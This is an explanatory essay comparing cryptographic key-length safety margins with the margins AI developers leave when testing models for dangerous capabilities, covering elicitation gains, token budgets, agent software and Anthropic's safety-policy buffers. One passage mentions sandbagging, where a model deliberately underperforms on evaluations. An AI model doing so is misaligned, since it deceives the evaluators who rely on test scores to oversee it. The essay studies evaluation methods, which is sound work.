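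SIKE failed even faster. Its designers meant it to set up keys that quantum computers could not break, using mathematics that cryptographers had studied for this purpose since 2011. In July 2022 NIST kept it as a candidate for standardisation. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that ran on an ordinary computer. A single processor core took about an hour to break the version intended to match 128-bit AES, and about 21 hours to break the one intended to match 256-bit AES. The stronger version should have taken about 2¹²⁸ times as long to break, but it took only about 21 times as long.

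The method was already vulnerable when it was proposed, because the attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Breaking the smaller version took an hour on one core, or roughly 2^43 clock cycles, so that version had about 85 bits less strength than its designers believed.

### Hash functions that weakened in stages

Hash functions need no key, but the length of their fingerprints limits their strength much as key length limits a cipher's. A forger looks for a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint. With an n-bit fingerprint, trial and error finds a collision after about 2^(n/2) attempts. MD5, which Ron Rivest designed in 1991, has 128-bit fingerprints and should have had 64 bits of strength. SHA-1, with 160-bit fingerprints, should have had 80.

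The first serious warning about MD5 came in 1996, when Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its central component. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced collisions in the complete function in 2004, in about an hour on a large IBM machine. Two years later a PC could do it in under a minute, and by the end of the decade MD5 had lost more than 40 of its 64 bits of collision resistance. Many organisations went on using it. In 2008 researchers with 200 PlayStation 3 consoles forged a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. In 2012 analysts found that the makers of Flame, a spying program, had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature.

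SHA-1 weakened more slowly. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues described an attack that would take about 2^69 operations instead of the expected 2^80, a loss of 11 bits. At the rate Lenstra and Verheul assumed for factoring methods, losing 11 bits takes more than 16 years. Nobody carried out a full attack until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found a collision with about 2^63 operations, using 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of GPU time. By 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin could spend about $75,000 to produce a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how both messages begin.

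A margin of 20 bits would have covered the 17 bits that SHA-1 had lost by 2017, and users had twelve years' notice. For MD5, the same margin would have fallen short by a factor of about a million. SIKE would have needed a margin of 85 bits, which nobody choosing one in 2021 would have considered.

### A break that cryptographers expect

In 1994 Peter Shor published a method for factoring numbers quickly on a large enough quantum computer. The work grows roughly as the cube of the number's length. Lengthening an RSA key from 2048 bits to 15,360 adds 144 bits of strength against an ordinary computer, according to NIST's table, but it adds fewer than nine against Shor's method.

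Cryptographers have therefore known for over thirty years what could break RSA, but not when. The date depends partly on how large a machine the attack needs, and that estimate keeps falling. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives these figures for a 2048-bit key, counted in physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits:

| Year of estimate | Physical qubits needed | Running time |
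|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 billion | – |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | 1 million | about a week |

The number fell a thousandfold in 13 years, halving about every 16 months. That is close to the 18 months Lenstra and Verheul assumed for ordinary factoring methods. Google attributes the last twentyfold reduction to better algorithms and error correction, which spreads each unit of data over many unreliable qubits so that the machine can detect and fix mistakes. Both estimates are based on the same hardware assumptions, so the reduction did not require better hardware. The new algorithm approximates the main calculation, and the new error correction packs idle data three times as densely.

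The 2025 machine is smaller but slower. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. Size is probably a harder obstacle than running time, though, since quantum computers with suitable error rates had only 100 to 1,000 qubits when Google published the new figure. Anyone forecasting when such a machine will exist has to guess how quickly qubit counts will rise and how quickly the requirement will fall.

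### The lattice papers

NIST's two most prominent post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are ML-KEM, for setting up keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The security of both depends on the difficulty of finding certain points in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the standards more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore these patterns and treat a structured lattice as if it were as hard to break as any other.

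Anthropic's papers, published on 30 November 2026, describe a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. The company had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. It estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

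The algorithm matters because the number of operations it needs grows more slowly than exponentially. For a fixed number of structured blocks in the lattice, it grows roughly as n to the power log n, where n is the size of each block. The standards use n = 256, so if every unknown constant were one, the attack would take 256^8, or 2^64, operations. Doubling n would raise this to only 2^81, whereas an exponential attack would go from 2^64 to 2^128. The gap between 2^64 and more than 2^1000 comes from the constants, so the formula is almost no help in judging the security of keys in use today. Lenstra warned in the 1990s against reading the sieve's formula as a count of operations, and his warning applies with much greater force here.

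The standards also reach their higher security levels by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, so their designers never relied on the kind of growth that the new algorithm undermines. CIRG still expects people to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and none at all on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for using unstructured lattices.

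According to The Record's *Feds* (2026), Anthropic said that the results have no practical consequences for current systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". A table of key lengths cannot record this loss of confidence. The estimated strength of ML-KEM has not changed, but cryptographers have more reason to doubt that the estimate will last.

Most of the advice that followed was to continue with existing plans. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Ryan advised people already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because making a mistake while rushing to change keys is the greater danger. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security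 Centre told organisations to keep to their existing timelines.

### What the December statements disclosed

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, and two other US agencies issued their joint statement about weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They played down the immediate danger (NSA, 2026). In a separate press release the same day, the NSA (2026) called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It advised those responsible for national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

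The difference in tone may reflect how long secrets need to stay protected. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. A weakness that doesn't threaten anyone's bank account this year could still expose those secrets.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

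By then neither the companies nor the US agencies had disclosed which algorithms the weaknesses affect, how many bits of strength those algorithms have lost, what an attack would cost, or whether it would need a quantum computer. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot recalculate the margin for any particular key.

Experts have tried to work out the answer from the NSA's technical guidance, which lists methods to find and remove, but the public statements do not settle it. Hurst reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, reads the list as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA already required larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits. Bellovin, like Valsorda, suspects some of the curves, and takes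 the continued acceptance of RSA as a hint that the AI systems have made no progress on factoring. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve, was broken, but noted that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

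The Record notes that the guidance does not call any of the listed methods broken. For systems that owners cannot upgrade yet, the guidance suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Longer keys remain the quickest remedy, even for an agency that wants to replace the whole family of methods.

NIST responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's published research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but wanted organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rest of the statement. NIST considers it prudent and urgent to re-evaluate projections of how long the older methods will remain adequate, because AI is producing ever more capable tools for analysis. It plans an earlier timetable for retiring those methods. It had settled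 the 2030 and 2035 dates only weeks before.

The statement does not give a new rate of progress to replace the old one. Lenstra projected the old rate forward, saying he saw no reason to expect the research community to change much. NIST now has such a reason, though too little is public to judge how large the change is.

### Protection that does not come from length

A margin in bits covers steady progress, but only a very large margin covers anything else. A margin on an AI capability threshold presumably has the same limit. If developers base it on the gains that prompting and tools have produced so far, it may not cover a training technique that nobody has thought of yet. Cryptographers also prepare for surprises in other ways.

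**Replacing the method.** Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic method quickly without rebuilding the system around it. The NSA asks for systems with enough spare processing power and memory for future algorithms, and for an inventory of where cryptography is in use, so that no outdated method is overlooked. It is most concerned about devices that check their own software with a signature method built into the hardware. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Hurst would go further and have organisations practise changing algorithms on live systems to find out what breaks.

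The move to post-quantum cryptography has a long way to go. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes Shachar Hirshberg, head of the security company Artemis, as saying that 95% of the certificates his company sees at its customers use 2048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum. But change can be fast where one company controls a bottleneck. Johnson reports that from 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will reject certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites) whose keys use P-256. Customers of those authorities have a little over three months to adapt. Google gave no reason for the decision.

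Soghoian fears that a hurried upgrade, as large as the Y2K repairs but without their years of planning and testing, could take down important systems. Cryptographic agility is supposed to prevent this by making replacement routine before an emergency.

Agility also does not protect ciphertext that an eavesdropper has already stored, just as an AI developer's new safeguards do not affect a stolen copy of its model.

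A hybrid key exchange combines the results of two different methods, so an attacker has to break both. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in a hybrid with the elliptic curve X25519. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, anyone who had recorded that traffic still had to break X25519 to read it.

A hybrid of two unrelated methods helps when the strength estimate for one of them turns out to be badly wrong. Its strength in bits doesn't reflect this benefit, because that figure assumes both estimates are right. Breaking two methods of 128 bits each takes 2^128 operations twice, or 2^129 in total, so the second method adds only one bit. A designer who judged only by the number of bits would use the extra computing for a longer key.

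The two methods also have to differ, or the same attack may break both. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. Many websites now use such a hybrid, combining ML-KEM with X25519. But if Valsorda is right about the smaller curves, ML-KEM may already be providing most of the security in those hybrids. According to Ivezic, NIST's October report confirmed a route to federal certification for products with hybrid key exchange.

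**Keeping alternatives ready.** A broken method can be replaced quickly only if an alternative is ready. After the attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, NIST held a competition for a new hash function and in 2012 chose one designed very differently from SHA-2, its existing standard. SHA-2 has held up, so the alternative has mainly been a backup. NIST has taken the same approach to post-quantum methods, with good reason. Dustin Moody, who leads that work, told Johnson that every round of evaluation so far had removed at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws.

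CIRG strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies prioritize more public-key methods with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. Structured lattices are efficient because of the same patterns that Anthropic's algorithm exploits. Less efficient methods would slow things down for every user, every day, to guard against a break that may never happen.

**Watching for partial breaks.** Users of MD5 had eight years' warning between Dobbertin's partial result and the first full collision, and users of SHA-1 had twelve years' warning. Cryptographers look for such warnings by attacking weakened versions of a method. For example, AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers measure their progress by how many rounds they can defeat and how much computation the attack takes. The rounds they cannot yet defeat are also a safety margin, though one measured in a unit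 specific to AES.

In July 2026, AI models contributed two results of this sort. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on seven rounds of AES, which had stood since 2013. The new attack needs 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, so it is not a practical threat. The model also broke two challenge keys for HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering, in a few hours on one server. A separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's process. No deployed system used HAWK, so none had to be changed.

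These warnings are unreliable. SIKE went from candidate standard to broken within a month, and the public learned of the AI companies' undisclosed findings from an announcement that something was already weaker than people had thought. Failed attacks are also informative if people report them. CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Without knowing the effort, an outsider cannot tell whether a method withstood months of serious work or a single afternoon of it.

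## How much capability is found after a model has been tested

Effort matters just as much when testing an AI model. If a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it, and the score is the same either way. Success shows that the model can do the task, so an evaluation gives a lower bound on what the model can do at the tested tasks, and better elicitation can only raise that bound.

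A high score can exaggerate the danger, because tests leave out obstacles that a real criminal would face, such as an alert defender or a lack of laboratory skill. But a developer checking whether a model is safely below a threshold has to worry mostly about low scores that understate what the model can do.

### Where the extra capability comes from

People can write better prompts for a model, give it tools, or run it inside agent software, which lets it take an action, see the result, keep notes and continue. They can also give it more computing time, so that it works longer on one attempt or makes many attempts and keeps the best. None of these methods changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights, or with access to a service for training the model, can also train it further on examples of the task.

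Better methods may not help if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to watch for it. METR based its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly on scores and partly on the model's written reasoning and what OpenAI said about the model's training and elicitation. A margin based on gains from models performing as well as they could would not cover sandbagging.

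### Compute-equivalent gain

A technique that adds ten points on a maths test and another that adds ten points on a programming test may differ greatly in importance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) puts such gains on one scale, in what seems to be the first systematic estimate of their size. The unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

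In one example, researchers trained a model to check answers to school maths problems. This checker rated 100 candidate answers to each problem and submitted the one it rated highest. A model with 6 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and a checker outscored a model with 175 billion parameters and no checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the checker's compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

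Davidson and colleagues applied this calculation to more than a dozen techniques from published papers, without running experiments of their own. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The table lists a selection, with added training as a share of the original training compute and running cost as a multiple of the cost without the technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training | Running cost |
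|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on several tests | none | 10 |
| Agent software that explores many solutions | over 10 on a programming test | none | 80 |
| Checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Further training on cleaned-up science papers | about 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder ones | 10% | 1 |
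| Training to follow instructions | over 3,900 in human ratings, none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more organisations could afford to improve such a model than to train one. These figures exclude labour. To train one improved checker, people had to mark 800,000 steps of reasoning, which must have taken thousands of hours.

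### What is wrong with the estimates

Most of the gains are bounds rather than measurements, because the papers cover only a few model sizes. The inventors of a technique also tend to report the tests on which it does best. In two cases the models differed in design or training data as well as in size, so the technique may not account for the whole gain.

Some of the larger models had also received less training than was ideal for their size. This made extra compute look less useful than it is, which inflated the estimated gain from any technique compared with it. When Davidson and colleagues used newer models to recalculate the gain from step-by-step reasoning, it was much smaller.

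The unit is useless when more training compute hardly improves the score, because any technique that helps at all then appears equivalent to a vast amount of extra compute. For one combination of techniques on a hard maths test, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of their figures of this kind were implausibly high. For much agent software they gave no figure, because a model without it could not attempt the task, however much compute was used to train it.

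A compute-equivalent gain holds only for a particular test and model size, unlike a Mips Year, which is a countable amount of work. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the estimates together showed the typical size of the benefit.

The figures also use the wrong baseline for setting a margin. They compare a model's performance with and without a technique, but a developer's testers already use tools and agent software, and instruction training is now standard. The test score therefore already includes most of those gains. A margin has to cover whatever people find beyond the testers' best effort.

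One entry in the survey is closer to that. In 2021, researchers trained a checker by telling it whether final answers were right. Two years later, another team trained one using people's marks on every step, which gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 8 over the older kind.

### Larger budgets

Since 2023, testers have measured some of these gains directly by running the same model in different ways. A common method is to change its budget, the number of tokens it may read and write while working on a task. (A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word.)

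*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, describes an experiment in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave hacking tasks to models released through November 2025, with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average, and every attempt cost less than $60.

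An evaluator could easily afford one long attempt at a task. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. An attacker who cares about a single target can avoid that expense, so he may be able to spend more on that target than the evaluator spent on any comparable task.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* also expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The exact figure of 14 hours is doubtful, because when AISI described the task set in May 2026, its longest task took a person 12 hours. But AISI also has a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with fewer than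 30 million tokens.

Results in other subjects were much more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple agent software and far more tokens than usual. Each model attempted every task ten times. The table shows the average gain from the larger budget across the six models, in percentage points.

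| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

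The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gains on them varied greatly between models. The software gains are small partly because testers already allow large budgets for software tasks. According to AISI, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times the usual one.

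AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. McFadyen and colleagues tested part of this idea by letting models submit several answers and, in half the attempts, telling them whether each was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even the 9 points overstate the gain, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model could have identified which one.

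A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. Someone making a biological weapon might have to wait days for the result of an experiment, so the gains from a larger budget on hacking tasks may be a poor guide to the gains near a biological threshold.

### Better agent software

METR measures time horizons with two general-purpose agent programs, ReAct and Triframe. Sceptics thought METR would get much better results with Claude Code and Codex, the products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes how METR tested this with two models.

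Claude Code and Codex did no better than ReAct and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how much depended on chance, Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, but its time horizon barely changed.

Part of the reason may be that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as they go. GPT-5 running in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR's adaptation of the products was also rough. A version of GPT-5 made for Codex might have done better, though METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

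The results on ARC-AGI-3 were very different. The test, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of simple puzzle games with no instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it takes compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. The model had to work out each game afresh at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the old record with a summary, the same model scored 38.3%.

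ARC Prize replied that it uses one setup for every company's models, without special settings, so that the comparison is fair. *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by The Decoder, adds that the two sides disagreed about whether the setup had really treated all models alike. But ARC Prize has since begun publishing two scores for each model, one from its standard setup and one from a setup adapted to the developer's own features:

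| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard score is better for comparing companies, but anyone setting a safety limit needs the higher score. In September the higher score also cost less to get. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a cost of about $19,000 with the adapted setup and $26,000 with the standard one. The gain from adapting the setup depended heavily on how much the model reasoned before acting. It was 36 points with the most reasoning and more than 80 with little reasoning.

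A developer would be unlikely to make this mistake with its own model. OpenAI, for example, already used both settings in its products. Outside evaluators are more likely to make it. OpenAI says it had previously traced at least one other surprisingly low public score to software that discarded a model's reasoning.

Developers can also miss a great deal. In the same month that OpenAI reached 38.3%, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same games. They did not change the weights. Their agent software has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. They did get a second try at games that went badly, and anyone can study the public games while designing software for them. OpenAI was also testing two settings rather than trying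 for the highest score. Even so, outsiders got a lot more out of the model than its developer had reported, a difference of 57 points.

### Gains on one model and gains between models

Between July and September, OpenAI's best score on the private ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard setup through progress from one model to the next. Running a single model differently raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Only this second kind of gain can overturn a safety judgement that a developer has already made, because a new model should get its own evaluation.

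Most published trends describe progress between models. AISI estimated that the time horizon on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, the increase from 2 hours to 14 hours that came from a larger budget equals about 13 months of progress between models, or less if progress has sped up. In May, AISI noted that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend, and it could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

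The two kinds of gain are also hard to separate, because newer models make better use of large budgets. AISI found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where the two oldest models stopped improving early while later ones generally kept going. An evaluator who never changes the budget will therefore tend to underestimate each new model by more than the last.

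### Whether anyone could forecast the gains

Larger token budgets are the most predictable source of capability found after testing. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. AISI is trying to develop ways to predict such results from cheaper runs. Tokens also tend to get cheaper, so a budget that only a rich attacker can afford today is one that others will be able to afford later, much as cheaper computers let smaller organisations break DES.

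Changing the agent software has no such regular effect. It made no measurable difference in METR's tests, but it raised one model's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 13% to 95%. Averaging those two results would not help much in predicting the next one. The effect depended on whether the original setup had deprived the model of something it needed, and nobody knew that it had on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI investigated.

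Forecasters also lack past data to extrapolate from. Brent and Silverman had decades of factoring results and still disagreed by 19 years about when 1024-bit keys could be broken. A comparable record for AI would require retesting one unchanged model every year with the best methods known by then. Davidson and colleagues proposed tracking how the gains grow over time, but the measurements made since then mostly compare two setups at about the same date. They show how much difference elicitation can make, but not how quickly people discover those gains.

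METR relies on a forecast when it judges whether further development is dangerous. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended its time horizon trend by six months under aggressive assumptions and concluded that the risk would be low if trends held, though it said it could not rule out a sudden break. That forecast covers progress from one model to the next, for which there are at least several years of data.

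### Whether the gains shrink as testers improve

There are good reasons to expect the gains from new techniques to shrink. Some techniques can only be discovered once. For example, after testers have learned to generate many answers and take the most common one, there may be no much better way to choose. Davidson and colleagues also suspected diminishing returns from combining techniques, because multiplying the separate gains would soon give absurd totals, but they had too little data to check. METR's result fits this view, because its programs were already good enough that specialised products added nothing. The two software tests fit it too, because evaluators who already used generous budgets had little left to find.

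But larger budgets and other techniques that add little to one model can add much more to a newer one. AISI says that until late 2025, larger budgets rarely made much difference on hacking tasks, because agents lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. An evaluator who noticed this could reasonably have kept budgets low, and would then have missed much of what models could do from November onward. Davidson and colleagues had seen the same pattern with other techniques. Step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones, and small models struggled to learn to use tools.

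The ARC-AGI-3 scores are not evidence of whether the gain from adapting a model is shrinking or growing. The gain fell from 37 points in September to 30 in November, but no model can score above 100%, so the gap had to narrow once the adapted score reached the top and the standard score kept rising.

Testers can probably exhaust the easy gains for a given model on a familiar kind of task. But on hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. None of the 2026 measurements included further training, which produced the largest gains in the 2023 survey.

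## What margins frontier safety policies contain

In their first frontier safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each stated how much a model could grow before they would test it again. Anthropic also gave a figure for the buffer between the point where its tests would trigger a warning and the point of danger. By the summer of 2026, none of these numbers remained in their policies. The later policies still leave a margin for capabilities that testers missed or that people will discover afterward, but they rarely state its size.

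### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) measured the growth of its models in effective compute, roughly the training compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. As with the compute-equivalent gain, a better method counts as extra compute. Anthropic planned to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during training, and also every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute.

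Suppose a dangerous ability would appear at 600 units of effective compute. A test with a sixfold buffer triggers a warning at 100 units. A model tested at 99 units falls just short of that, so training continues. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at 396 units, and triggers the warning while the model is still a third below the dangerous level. In the worst case, the growth between tests uses up a factor of four and leaves a factor of about 1.5. If we count doublings, as cryptographers count bits, the buffer is 2.6 doublings, and the wait between tests can use up two of them.

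Most of the buffer therefore covered the risk that Anthropic's own training runs would overshoot the threshold before anyone noticed. The definition of a dangerous model included a separate allowance for elicitation. A model needed Anthropic's third safety level (ASL-3) if it already had the dangerous ability, or if someone could bring it out with further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. For a model as expensive to train as GPT-4, that limit is about $500,000. The allowance covered fine-tuning, agent software, tools and prompts, and Anthropic included it partly because a thief could do such work on a stolen model.

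But it covered only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. The gain from any technique invented between tests had to fit within whatever was left of the sixfold buffer. Most of the gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey were far larger than the factor of 1.5 that might remain, though testers already used some of those techniques. Anthropic recognised this difficulty and suggested that higher safety levels might need tests at every doubling, or a larger buffer to allow for how fast elicitation was improving.

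The policy also covered what Anthropic would do if a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had indicated. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and examine how existing customers were using it. It expected that, because of the buffer, it would usually not need to withdraw the model.

The policy does not derive the number six and justifies it only as being larger than four. Six was also a target rather than a minimum, because Anthropic could write a new test if the existing one gave its warning too early, leaving a buffer of more than six.

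### Why the number went

Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% allowance in October 2024. In a review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish a sixfold buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some of the tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The gain from step-by-step reasoning alone could exceed the buffer, by the higher of Davidson and colleagues' estimates. Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

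The general reason, according to the current policy's changelog, is that specific methods go out of date as research advances, and Anthropic considered the science of evaluation "not currently mature enough" to predict confidently the precise buffer required. The objection is fair. Lenstra and Verheul could calculate how many bits of security a year of progress would remove because they had a formula for the work an attack takes and a record of past attacks, and Anthropic had no equivalent of either. Still, the measurement had failed, and Anthropic responded by no longer requiring one.

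Anthropic had defended its rough estimates by saying that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and it warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Nearly two years on, it has not restored the number, although its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned AI that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

The 2024 revision kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic had found that testing so often left its teams too little time to improve the tests. In one round, they finished three days late because they were refining their elicitation.

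### Headroom and the burden of proof

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy included a margin but did not quantify it. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". By "widely accessible" it meant techniques available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Like Blaze and colleagues, who sorted attackers by budget, Anthropic was choosing which attacker to guard against. The margin did not cover richer attackers or surprising advances.

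A footnote adds that Anthropic leaves "headroom" in case someone produces a model that crosses a threshold, either by modifying the tested model through one of Anthropic's fine-tuning products or by stealing it "in the months following testing". In key length terms, the headroom has a protection period of a few months, but a thief can keep a stolen model for much longer. Anthropic said the size of these future effects was very difficult to estimate, and asked its staff only for informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve before the next full round of tests.

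A rule about the burden of proof mattered more in practice. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic anticipated that this might apply for a substantial period to models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. The margin this rule provides depends on how precise the tests are and how readily the developer decides that a model is far enough below the threshold. The rule applies much earlier when the tests are vague, but adds almost no margin when they are precise enough for testers to clear a model just below the threshold.

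Anthropic used an easier test as an early checkpoint for its thresholds on automated AI research. The test was whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could not was too weak to automate a researcher's work, so failing the test was enough to show that it was below the thresholds. This avoided a lot of argument as long as models kept failing.

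### Version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The newest version on its policy page on 2 December was 3.4, from July.

Version 3.4 sets no interval in effective compute and does not mention headroom. For each threshold, it calls for "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but commits itself to less. GovAI points out that earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic explains that nobody can yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

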